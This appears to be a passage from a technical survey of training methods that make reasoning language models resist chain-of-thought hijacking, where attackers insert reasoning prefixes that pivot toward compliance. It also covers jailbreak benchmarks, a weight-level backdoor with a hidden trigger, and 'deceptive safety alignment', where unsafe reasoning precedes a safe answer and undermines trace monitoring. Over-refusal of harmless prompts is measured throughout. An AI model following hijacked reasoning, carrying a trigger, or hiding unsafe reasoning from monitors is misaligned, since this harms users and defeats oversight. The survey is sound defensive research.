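### Temptations, hesitations and corrections

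*AdvChain* uses two types of training example. A temptation-correction example starts from a harmful prompt, and the researchers build it as follows:

1. They take a safe trace with steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ that leads to a refusal.
2. A strong teacher model chooses a point after step *k* where a change of direction would read naturally. There it inserts a temptation, a passage in which the reasoning begins to justify the request and consider how to fulfill it.
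3. The teacher adds a correction that identifies the danger, rejects the justification and returns to the refusal.
4. The researchers join the pieces, smooth the wording where necessary, and keep the refusal as the final answer.

The finished trace is

*z*_adv = (*s*₁ … *s*ₖ, temptation, correction, *s*ₖ₊₁ … *s*ₙ)

A hesitation-correction example has the same structure but starts from a harmless prompt and a helpful trace. The inserted passage wrongly treats the request as harmful and concludes that the model should refuse, and the correction identifies the false alarm. For example, if the user asks how to kill a computer process, the passage might treat the word "kill" as a sign of violence before the correction states what the user means.

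The harmful prompts and their safe traces come from STAR-1, and the harmless ones from its companion set of 915 examples. The final dataset has 800 temptation-correction and 200 hesitation-correction examples. Training makes five passes over it in batches of 128, or about 40 updates, as in STAR-1's original training. The two datasets are also the same size and contain mostly the same kind of prompts, so STAR-1 is a fairly well-matched comparison. They differ in the inserted passages and the 200 harmless prompts.

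To choose the mix, the researchers kept the total at 1,000 examples and varied the proportions. A larger share of temptation-correction examples reduced the attack success rate, while a larger share of hesitation-correction examples reduced refusals of harmless prompts. The drop in refusals may come from the corrected hesitations or from the harmless prompts and helpful answers, since each hesitation-correction example contains both. Wang and colleagues had already reduced STAR-1's over-refusal with harmless examples that contained no hesitation. A version with 200 ordinary harmless examples would show how much the hesitations contribute, but *AdvChain* does not include one.

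### Learning the mistake along with the correction

*AdvChain* keeps the training objective of the earlier datasets and applies it to the whole trace, mistakes included. With *t* for the temptation and *r* for the correction, the log-probability of each example splits into four terms:

log π(*z*_adv, *y* | *x*) = log π(*s*₁…*s*ₖ | *x*)
+ log π(*t* | *x*, *s*₁…*s*ₖ)
+ log π(*r* | *x*, *s*₁…*s*ₖ, *t*)
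+ log π(*s*ₖ₊₁…*s*ₙ, *y* | *x*, *s*₁…*s*ₖ, *t*, *r*)

The model learns from the third term to correct the temptation, but it also learns from the second to write the temptation after reasoning that was going well. The same applies to the hesitations.

Whether this does harm depends on how much each probability changes. Let *q* be the chance that the model starts down a harmful path on its own, and *c* the chance that it then corrects itself. The chance of an unsafe answer by this route is *q*(1 − *c*). Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2 before training, which gives 0.24. If training raises *c* to 0.9 and leaves *q* alone, the result is 0.03. If it also raises *q* to 0.8, the result is 0.08, which is still an improvement but a smaller one. If *c* only reaches 0.7 while *q* rises to 0.8, the risk is 0.24, the same as before training.

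Training on *AdvChain* helped overall. On WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, R1-7B's attack success rate was 26.0% before training, 17.3% after training on STAR-1 and 9.0% after training on *AdvChain*. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *AdvChain* did slightly worse than STAR-1 on two sets of plainly harmful requests, with attack success rates of 4.0% against 2.5% and 1.0% against 0.5%. It did much better on a collection of jailbreak prompts, where the rate was 17.4% with *AdvChain* and 37.2% with STAR-1. The added corrections seem to matter most when the prompt is designed to mislead the model. But these results don't show how much better the model would be if training had left out the second term.

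Several other methods exclude the flawed reasoning from the loss, usually by masking it. The masked tokens stay in the example as context, so the model learns what to write after them. In Safety Backtrack, Mao and colleagues let the model write its own unsafe reasoning, have it add a self-check that reconsiders the faulty part, and train only on the self-check and the final answer. They also trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without the mask. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

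| Test | Before training | Trained on the full trace | Trained with the flawed part masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-bench (harmful requests) | 45.45 | 23.64 | 16.14 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 13.62 | 5.37 | 1.45 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 38.80 | 22.40 | 8.00 |
| PAIR (automated attack) | 81.71 | 59.76 | 26.83 |

Training on the full trace still made the model safer, but only 40% to 74% as much as masking did, and the gap was widest under PAIR. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn the mistake along with the correction. The effect may be smaller for *AdvChain*, whose temptations are detours in otherwise safe traces, whereas a Safety Backtrack example contains all of the model's original unsafe reasoning. *AdvChain* doesn't report results for a masked version, which would test this.

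*STAR-S*, which repeatedly retrains a model on its own reasoning about safety rules, also excludes flawed text from the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for general problem solving, training a model to criticize and revise wrong first answers without training it to produce them.

Another option is to delete the harmful text. *SafeRI* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, cuts each unsafe response just before its first clearly risky token. It then trains an add-on component to continue from there with a short transition, such as a statement that it should stop, followed by a safe ending. The model never sees the harmful part, so it cannot learn to write it, but unlike with masking, it also gets no practice at recovering once harmful reasoning is under way.

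Corrective intervention, a 2025 method by Yichi Zhang, Yue Ding and others, instead trains on preferences. *Self-ReSET* describes it as inserting cues such as "wait" to turn a trace back toward safety, and lists it among methods that use direct preference optimization. This technique trains the model on pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. It can therefore push the model away from a flawed continuation, while masking only avoids training the model to produce it.

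### The CoT-Hijack test

*AdvChain*'s most direct test of hijacking uses 150 prefixes, made from the safe reasoning traces behind R1-7B's correct refusals. A strong model rewrote each trace to include a "pivot", a thought that shifts the reasoning from refusal toward compliance. Each tested model then continued from the rewritten traces, and an attack counted as successful if Llama-Guard judged the final answer unsafe.

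The table gives the results for models based on R1-7B and the percentage of harmless prompts each refused. The researchers trained the STAR-1, SafeChain and UnsafeChain versions on 1,000 examples each, and used the published RealSafe-R1 model, which was trained on 15,000. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 150 | Attack success rate | XSTest safe prompts refused | WildJailbreak harmless prompts refused |
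|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 112 | 74.67% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| UnsafeChain | 91 | 60.67% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| STAR-1 | 82 | 54.67% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| SafeChain | 66 | 44.00% | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 22 | 14.67% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| *AdvChain* | 14 | 9.33% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

The first row shows that R1-7B gave unsafe answers to three quarters of these requests when given the rewritten trace as a prefix, though it had refused all of them when it wrote its own trace. Training on STAR-1 had reduced the attack success rate to 6.0% on StrongREJECT, but the rate on CoT-Hijack was still 54.67%. The tests use different prompts, but those in CoT-Hijack should be easier, since the model had refused them all even before this training. Good results on ordinary prompts therefore don't reliably predict how a model will behave when someone tampers with its trace.

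*AdvChain* and RealSafe-R1 resisted far better than the others, but RealSafe-R1 also refused about two thirds of XSTest's safe prompts. *AdvChain* refused 18.0% of them, barely more than the original model. It also kept most of its reasoning ability. Across three mathematics and programming tests on two base models, five of the six scores fell, none by more than two percentage points.

A keyword search found refusals in 74.00% of *AdvChain*'s responses to the hijacked prefixes and in 84.67% of RealSafe-R1's. At least 25 of *AdvChain*'s 150 responses were therefore neither unsafe nor recognizable as refusals. These responses may have redirected the user to something harmless, but the scores do not distinguish useful replies from confused ones.

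### Familiar prefixes and small differences

*AdvChain* built the test prefixes in much the same way as its training data, which gave models trained on that data an advantage. In both, a strong model takes a safe trace that leads to a refusal and inserts a turn toward compliance. The training data then shows a correction, which the model has to supply itself in the test. None of the other datasets contains anything like this. The result is good evidence that *AdvChain* teaches models to correct such turns, and that the skill carries over to new prompts. It is much weaker evidence about prefixes with another structure, such as reasoning that is harmful from the first sentence or that never makes an obvious turn.

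The researchers gave every model the same prefixes, built from R1-7B's traces, so the attack they call "adaptive" was not tailored to any of the defenses. An attacker who knew about *AdvChain* might, for example, write a prefix in which the reasoning has already raised and dismissed the expected correction. *Self-ReSET* discusses *AdvChain* but does not test it, so it does not provide an independent check of the original figures either.

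The difference between *AdvChain* and RealSafe-R1 is also small enough to be due to chance. If the 150 results for each model are independent, the calculation is:

*p*₁ = 14/150 = 0.093 and *p*₂ = 22/150 = 0.147

pooled rate = (14 + 22)/300 = 0.12

standard error = √[0.12 × 0.88 × (1/150 + 1/150)] = 0.0375

*z* = 0.0533/0.0375 = 1.42

If the two models were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would appear about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for RealSafe-R1's additional vulnerability runs from about −2 to +13 percentage points, which includes zero. Both models faced the same 150 prefixes, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but it would require the result for each prefix. In an exact paired test, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 12 of *AdvChain*'s 14 failures were on prefixes that also defeated RealSafe-R1.

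The same calculation gives *z* = 8.4 for the comparison with STAR-1, so chance cannot explain that difference. Chance also cannot explain the difference in over-refusal, since RealSafe-R1 refused 166 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and *AdvChain* refused 45. The data support the claim that *AdvChain* matches RealSafe-R1's resistance to these prefixes with far fewer needless refusals, but not that it resists them better. The harmless prompts in *AdvChain*'s training data may account for much of the difference in refusals, since RealSafe-R1's training data had none.

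The results on Qwen3-4B are less clear. The original model gave unsafe answers to 45 of the 150 prefixes, the SafeChain version to 21, the STAR-1 version to 19 and the *AdvChain* version to 13. *AdvChain* therefore has no demonstrable advantage here over STAR-1, the flawless traces it was built from (*z* = 1.1). One possible reason is that the prefixes imitate R1-7B's reasoning, which may have less influence on a model from another family. The lower attack success rates also leave less room for any defense to stand out.

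### Keeping the mistake in the trace or writing it out

Like Safety Backtrack, Mao and colleagues' second method, Safety Recomposition, starts from the model's own traces for 15,000 harmful requests. Each trace has a part that recognizes the risk, a part that analyzes it and a part that decides how to respond. Safety Backtrack keeps all three and adds a self-check at the end. Safety Recomposition keeps the first part and has the model rewrite the other two so that the finished trace contains no mistake. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole trace is then safe without a mask.

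Safety Backtrack did no better on safety than Safety Recomposition, which suggests that the training examples don't need to include the error. Averaged over five safety tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave unsafe responses in 11.48% of cases with Safety Backtrack and 11.46% with Safety Recomposition, down from 41.72% before training. At 32 billion parameters, the averages were 9.88% and 6.13%, down from 39.81%. Both methods also preserved reasoning performance much better than STAR-1. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on four reasoning tests was 85.77% before training, 83.57% with Safety Backtrack, 84.91% with Safety Recomposition and 76.95% with STAR-1.

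These figures suggest that much of the benefit comes from starting with the model's own reasoning and changing only the faulty part. They do not show whether a model needs to see mistakes to withstand hijacking, because the tests changed only the prompt. A model trained with Safety Recomposition has not practiced continuing from someone else's flawed trace, so Safety Backtrack should have an advantage there. All the training requests were harmful, and the benchmarks in the main comparison do not measure over-refusal.

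*STAR-S* offers some evidence for including mistakes. For each request, the researchers start a new trace with part of an answer the model originally wrote without any safety rules. The model is then shown the rules and has to recover from that opening through reasoning. If it still fails to refuse a harmful request, they add a hint that the request is harmful and that the opening may be flawed. A classifier checks the results, and the researchers train the model only on what it wrote after the flawed opening.

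Across six collections of jailbreak prompts, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model gave safe responses 21.9% of the time before training and 93.6% afterwards. Fine-tuning on traces that the model wrote under the same rules, but without flawed openings, hints or repeated rounds, raised the rate to only 81.1%. The difference between the two methods was largest for encrypted requests, at 89.9% against 61.2%. Removing the flawed openings made the model less safe, but that version also lacked the hints, which separately improved safety.

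Here too, the tests changed only the prompt, so training on flawed openings apparently helped against attacks that look nothing like them. One explanation is that a jailbreak prompt leads the model to write a similar opening itself. *STAR-S* takes its openings from the model being trained, which partly answers the objection that fixed examples miss the errors a model makes. But they come from the original version of that model, whose mistakes may differ from those that remain after training.

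### Repairing a deliberately corrupted model

All of these methods assume that the model's weights are trustworthy and that the attack comes through the prompt or the trace. *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has altered the weights, and therefore π itself. For example, a user might download an add-on that is advertised as improving an open model's reasoning but also makes the model produce harmful reasoning and answers whenever a hidden trigger appears in the prompt.

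Chang and colleagues tried to repair models corrupted in this way by fine-tuning them on new three-part traces. The first part analyzes the safety of the request, the second works on the task, and the third checks whether the answer implied by the second is compatible with the safety analysis. The defender does not need to know the trigger, which matters because someone who has downloaded a corrupted add-on normally wouldn't know it.

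On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the trigger had an attack success rate of 99% in both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. After the repair, the rate was 1% in the Qwen model and 0% in the Llama model. The models' scores on a school mathematics test fell by only one or two percentage points, with a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct.

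The repair had a larger effect on harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of XSTest prompts that each corrupted model refused outright before and after the repair.

| Model | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 15 | 34 | 87 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 30 | 96 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 14 | 22 | 97 | 90 |

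The gap between the refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts shrank by 15 to 20 points in every model. The repair removed the triggered behavior but made the models worse at telling dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

Unlike *AdvChain*'s examples, the repair traces contain no hijacked reasoning for the model to recognize and reject. Training on them replaces one habit of reasoning with another. This was enough to suppress the trigger that Chang and colleagues had planted, but it gives the model no direct practice at recovering from a flawed prefix that an attacker inserts.

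## Reinforcement learning from unsafe starting points

In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies a prewritten recovery, whereas reinforcement learning can start it from an unsafe point and reward it for recovering on its own. Peng and colleagues based their method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), on this idea, releasing it in October 2025 and revising it in August 2026.

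RECAP grew out of the researchers' experiment with 200-word prefixes from other models. The table gives the full results as the percentage of safe responses on StrongREJECT.

| Start of the trace | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 14.01 | 35.94 | 57.83 | 67.75 | 72.20 | 95.21 |
| 200 words from R1-1.5B | 13.31 | 20.77 | 45.05 | 47.59 | 35.14 | 76.68 |
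| 200 words from R1-32B | 51.12 | 63.58 | 71.24 | 69.33 | 74.44 | 84.35 |

Inserting text does little by itself. R1-1.5B and R1-32B scored about the same as before when they continued from their own earlier reasoning. The effect depends on whether the prefix is better or worse than what the model would have written. The R1-32B prefix helped the four weaker R1 models but lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 11 points, presumably because Qwen3-4B was already safer than R1-32B. The pattern was similar on a standard mathematics test, where R1-32B's score fell from 89.8% to 82.8% after a prefix from R1-1.5B, while R1-1.5B's score rose from 77.8% to 91.2% after a prefix from R1-32B.

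### How RECAP creates bad openings

Peng and colleagues set up the training as follows:

1. They collected 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems.
2. For each harmful prompt, R1-7B wrote five reasoning traces. The researchers kept one that Llama-Guard judged unsafe or, if there was none, the one it rated least likely to be safe.
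3. For the harmless prompts, they needed the opposite mistake. They fine-tuned a copy of R1-7B on STAR-1's harmful requests until it refused too readily, and collected its reasoning.
4. The first 500 words of these traces became prefixes for half of the harmful and harmless prompts. The remaining prompts, including all the mathematics problems, had no prefix.
5. The model in training wrote 16 continuations, or rollouts, for each prompt. Scoring models then judged only the final response: its safety for harmful prompts, its helpfulness for harmless ones and its correctness for mathematics.
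6. The update made rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The refusing prefixes keep the model from treating every doubtful opening as a reason to refuse. But every prefix in training is wrong, so a model could also earn rewards by always contradicting the start of its trace. The prompts without prefixes discourage this shortcut because they require the model to build on its own reasoning.

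For the update, RECAP uses DAPO, a variant of the group-based method in *DeepSeek-R1*. It maximizes the average over prompts of

J = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min[*r*ᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(*r*ᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) · Aᵢ], summed over rollouts *i* and tokens *t* > ℓ

Here ℓ is the length of the prefix in tokens, or zero if there is none, and N is the number of tokens the model wrote itself across the group. The ratio *r*ᵢₜ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single step. Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage, its reward standardized within the group as in *DeepSeek-R1*. RECAP's only change to the formula is to count only the tokens after the prefix.

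### What a group of rollouts teaches

Suppose that the model writes four continuations of an unsafe prefix, and only the first ends in a safe answer. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0:

average = 0.25

standard deviation = √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4] = 0.433

advantage of the success = (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73

advantage of each failure = (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

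Every token in the successful continuation receives a weight of 1.73, and every token in the other three receives −0.58. The update therefore favors the whole successful continuation, and no one has to identify which sentence led to the recovery.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the advantages. With *k* successes among G rollouts, each success has an advantage of √[(G − *k*)/*k*] and each failure −√[*k*/(G − *k*)]. In a group of 16, a single success has an advantage of 3.87, so rare recoveries strongly influence the update.

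All rollouts in a group share the same prefix, and their advantages sum to zero. Even if the objective included the prefix tokens, their contributions would therefore cancel out at the start of an update. Excluding them from the objective matters less than masking does in supervised fine-tuning, but it still prevents a 500-word prefix from diluting the average over tokens.

If all four continuations fail, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The update has no better continuation to favor, so the model learns nothing from the group. RECAP discards such groups, along with groups in which every reward is above a set threshold. The chance of at least one recovery is calculated in the same way as the chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds. If the model recovers on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a recovery. If it recovers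 on 10%, the chance is 81%. RECAP can thus strengthen recoveries that the model already makes occasionally, but it cannot produce the first one. Before training, R1-8B already responded safely to 45% of StrongREJECT's prompts after an unsafe prefix, so this was not an obstacle for it.

A bad prefix can make a prompt more useful for training a model that is already fairly safe. If the model handles a harmful prompt safely 99% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 rollouts are safe, in which case the model learns little from the group. If a prefix lowers the success rate to 80%, that chance drops to 3%. Peng and colleagues don't measure this effect, but it fits their results.

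### What the prefixes add

The table shows the results for R1-8B. The first four columns are safety scores, and the XSTest column is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model helped with. Fortress is a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety. "Fine-tuning" and "DAPO" are models that Peng and colleagues trained on the same prompts as RECAP.

| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, unsafe prefix | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
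|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 60.83 | 90.40 |
| SafeChain | 68.05 | 60.38 | 46.60 | 65.56 | 90.40 |
| STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 75.50 | 78.49 | 78.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.48 | 57.51 | 71.60 | 74.25 | 80.00 |
| DAPO | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 68.86 | 78.00 |
| RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 86.84 | 91.87 |

DAPO is the most informative comparison because it is RECAP without the prefixes. On plain harmful requests, DAPO achieved nearly all of RECAP's improvement. The prefixes added 19 points when the test trace also began with unsafe reasoning, 16 on WildJailbreak and 18 on Fortress. For R1-14B, the prefixes added 18, 14 and 12 points on these three tests but nothing on plain harmful requests.

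The comparison with STAR-1 is less reliable. *Self-ReSET* measured 99.8% on StrongREJECT for a STAR-1 version of R1-8B, far above the 77.00% here, which is another sign that STAR-1's results depend heavily on the training setup. The reduction in over-refusal also varies by model. For R1-8B, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model helped with was 14 points higher with RECAP than with DAPO, but for R1-14B both methods scored 96.80%.

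The unsafe prefixes came from R1-7B in training and from R1-1.5B in the test, so the test prefixes had a new source but contained a familiar kind of mistake. WildJailbreak and Fortress are better evidence that the skill transfers, because the model wrote the whole trace in those tests. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model reconsidered its earlier reasoning in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% for DAPO.

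The timing of these reconsiderations also makes the contradiction shortcut less likely. When the trace began with an unsafe prefix, only 31% of first reconsiderations came in the first quarter of the text the model added, and 12% came in the last quarter. A model that merely rejected its opening would probably do so sooner.

Three human annotators rated 250 responses to prompts from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and judged 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe, compared with 82.0% of DAPO's. RECAP also performed better than Backtracking, an earlier method that trains a model to output a special reset token and start again. On R1-8B, Backtracking scored 67.51% after unsafe prefixes and 74.00% on WildJailbreak.

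The model benefits even without finely graded rewards. When Peng and colleagues replaced the continuous safety score with a safe-or-unsafe label, as in the worked example, RECAP scored 82.15% on WildJailbreak and DAPO scored 72.85%, which reduced RECAP's advantage from 16 points to 9.

### Why safe prefixes do worse than none

Peng and colleagues also trained R1-8B on the same harmful prompts with different prefixes. The unsafe prefixes came from R1-1.5B and the safe ones from STAR-1.

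| Prefixes in training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, unsafe prefix | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Training with safe prefixes improved the model's performance on WildJailbreak by only about nine points compared with before any training. Peng and colleagues explain that the model can exploit a safe prefix by simply continuing it to earn the reward. The objective makes this worse because it excludes the prefix tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the safe opening itself. If nearly every rollout succeeds, the rewards also differ too little for the model to learn much from them. Supervised fine-tuning can use the same STAR-1 traces well because it trains the model to reproduce them from the first word.

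Training from flawed openings also helped in mathematics. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reach correct answers after openings taken from a much weaker model's wrong solutions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 39.6% on five reasoning tests after ordinary group-based training, 42.2% after training with wrong openings, and 36.6% after training with correct ones.

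In separate experiments on R1-8B, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts that had a prefix and the length of the prefix. They used only the safety and over-refusal prompts in these experiments, and added prefixes only to the harmful ones.

| Setting | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| 25% of harmful prompts | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 79.25 | 92.00 |
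| 75% | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 80.40 | 89.80 |
| 100 words | 73.85 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 79.45 | 92.00 |
| 500 words | 83.71 | 91.20 |
| 700 words | 80.55 | 86.80 |

When 25% of training examples included unsafe prefixes, the model resisted such prefixes much better than when none did (95.21% against 87.54%), but it did no better on WildJailbreak. At 100%, the model never practiced starting to reason about a harmful request on its own, and safety dropped again. The researchers chose 50% because higher shares reduced helpfulness, although 75% was safer.

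Longer prefixes helped up to about 500 words, presumably because they made recovery harder. At 700 words, both safety and helpfulness declined. Small differences in the table may be noise, since models trained without prefixes scored from 63.40% to 72.90% across Peng and colleagues' experiments, which used different sets of prompts.

A fixed length is unlikely to suit every prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust it separately for each problem, according to the share *a* of rollouts that recover:

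new share of the wrong solution shown = old share + 0.2 × (*a* − 0.75)

The share of the wrong solution shown to the model stays between 0 and 50%. It rises by 5 percentage points next time if all 16 rollouts recover and falls by 5 points if only eight do. This keeps each problem near a 75% success rate, where most groups of rollouts contain both successes and failures. RECAP has no comparable adjustment.

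### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP's reward depends only on the final response, so a model can earn it without reasoning safely. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues tested for this in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) by using RECAP to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had distilled from a newer version of R1. After unsafe prefixes, the share of safe answers rose from 87.9% to 99.4%, which independently confirms that the method works. But the share of reasoning traces with a sentence in which the model recognized the harm and therefore refused, stopped or changed direction rose only from 53.4% to 57.8%.

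A trace can also be safe without such a sentence, so Zhou and colleagues counted a trace as unsafe only if it lacked one and a classifier judged the whole trace unsafe. By this measure, the trace and the answer differed in safety in 29% of cases. Almost every answer was safe, so nearly all of these cases must have been unsafe traces followed by safe answers.

Zhou and colleagues call this "deceptive safety alignment", but the measure compares two pieces of text and does not detect intent to deceive. The mismatch may not harm someone who reads only the answer, but it matters more if the developer displays the trace or relies on it to monitor the model.

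Their alternative, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), keeps prefixes for half the training prompts but gives half of the reward on harmful ones for the reasoning:

R = ½ · R_trace · (1 − *k*/N) + ½ · R_answer

R_trace and R_answer are safety scores from 0 to 1. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and *k* is the number of sentences before the first one in which the model recognizes the harm and acts on it. If there is no such sentence, *k* equals N and the reasoning reward is 0. For example, if a 20-sentence trace has a safety score of 0.8 and the model first does this in the sixth sentence, *k* is 5 and the reasoning adds ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3 to the reward. A fully safe answer adds 0.5.

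With SARA, 75.1% of traces contained a sentence of the required kind, and mismatches fell to 15%. The share of safe answers fell slightly, to 97.4%. The 75.1% figure probably overstates the method's effect, because the same judge identified these sentences in the test and supplied part of the reward in training.

A simpler version used only R_trace as its reward for harmful prompts and did not use that judge in training. It reduced mismatches to 16% and kept safe answers at 99.4%. This is better evidence that rewarding the reasoning makes it safer, and it suggests that a safe answer usually follows without a separate reward.

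Scoring the trace can reward reasoning that merely looks good, a risk that deliberative alignment avoids. SARA is especially vulnerable to this because it rewards a safety sentence more the earlier it appears.

### Recovering from the model's own mistakes

RECAP's prefixes are fixed before training begins, while the mistakes that the model makes change as it learns. *Self-ReSET*, released in May 2026, keeps collecting new ones:

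1. The model generates reasoning traces and answers for ordinary training prompts.
2. A guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of a trace as safe, controversial or unsafe, based on the text so far. Two consecutive labels other than "safe" mark the trace as unsafe.
3. The researchers cut the trace at the first flagged token and store the opening along with its prompt.
4. The store, called a buffer, holds 256 openings. When it is full, each new opening replaces the oldest one.
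5. Training draws on the buffer first and returns to ordinary prompts when the buffer is empty. The model writes 16 continuations of each stored opening, and the update covers only the new text.
6. A harmful prompt earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer, and a harmless prompt earns 1 for a safe answer that is not a refusal. Anything else earns 0.

Each stored opening *z*₁ … *z*ₜ ends at the first token labelled unsafe. The researchers found that cutting this early, before the model has developed the harmful line of reasoning, made recovery easier to learn. It should also reduce the number of groups in which every rollout fails. Continuations of stored openings are never added to the buffer, which prevents errors from compounding.

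The training set contained 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts from STAR-1 and WildJailbreak, all of them plain requests, so disguised requests appeared only in the tests. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two sets of disguised requests. All the trained versions come from *Self-ReSET*, which reimplemented RECAP because RECAP's code was not yet public.

| Training | WildJailbreak, R1-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B | Fortress, R1-7B | Fortress, R1-8B | Fortress, Qwen3-8B |
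|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| SafeChain | 59.6 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| STAR-1 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| DAPO | 70.5 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| RECAP | 74.9 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 62.5 |
| *Self-ReSET* | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 77.2 |

On WildJailbreak, R1-7B scored 91.3% with *Self-ReSET*, compared with 74.9% with RECAP and 75.0% with STAR-1. For R1-8B, the margin over RECAP was only 1.6 points, in a test with 250 prompts and four responses to each. On HarmBench, which uses plain requests, R1-7B scored 92.4% with STAR-1, 86.1% with DAPO and 85.1% with *Self-ReSET*. However, it refused far more harmless requests with STAR-1, helping with 73.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 96.4% with *Self-ReSET*.

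These benchmark scores count every safe answer, including those that follow a trace with no mistakes. To isolate recovery, the researchers also measured how often the answer was safe when the guard had flagged the trace as unsafe. On WildJailbreak and Fortress, models trained with *Self-ReSET* recovered substantially more often than the original models and those trained with the other reinforcement learning methods.

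In another test, the models started from unsafe traces collected on WildJailbreak and cut to various lengths. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after the first 50 tokens of a trace and after the full trace.

| Training | R1-7B, 50 tokens | R1-7B, full | R1-8B, 50 tokens | R1-8B, full | Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | Qwen3-8B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
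| DAPO | 31.3 | 11.5 | 52.8 | 22.0 | 56.6 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 | 14.5 | 72.4 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
| *Self-ReSET* | 74.8 | 39.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

Some of *Self-ReSET*'s advantage over RECAP is to be expected because this test closely resembles its training, much as *AdvChain*'s hijacking test resembles *AdvChain*'s training. Even with *Self-ReSET*, R1-7B gave unsafe answers in 60% of cases after a full unsafe trace. Qwen3-8B's safety declined much less as the unsafe reasoning grew longer.

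### Whether it matters who made the mistake

*Self-ReSET* argues that fixed prefixes help stronger models less. In its tests, RECAP scored 4 to 5 points above DAPO on WildJailbreak for the two R1 models but 2.6 points below it for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three at mathematics. The paper suggests that prefixes from another model cover only a small part of the possible errors, and that a stronger model makes different ones.

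Peng and colleagues obtained a different result with Qwen3-4B, which scored 90.65% on WildJailbreak when trained with RECAP and 80.72% with DAPO. The RECAP score was nearly the same, 89.88%, when the prefixes came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of R1-7B. Prefixes from weaker models in other families can therefore help a Qwen3 model considerably.

The two results come from models that differed in size and training. *Self-ReSET* used safe-or-unsafe rewards, which also reduced RECAP's advantage in Peng and colleagues' own experiment but did not eliminate it. Three models from different families are also too few to separate the effect of reasoning ability from the effects of their other differences. The claim about stronger models therefore remains doubtful, although *Self-ReSET* did better than the reimplemented RECAP on both sets of disguised requests for all three models.

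Xu and colleagues compared sources of mistakes directly, but in mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 42.2% with openings from a weak outside model and 40.7% with wrong solutions it had written itself before training. The latter was about the same as the 40.5% it averaged with random tokens.

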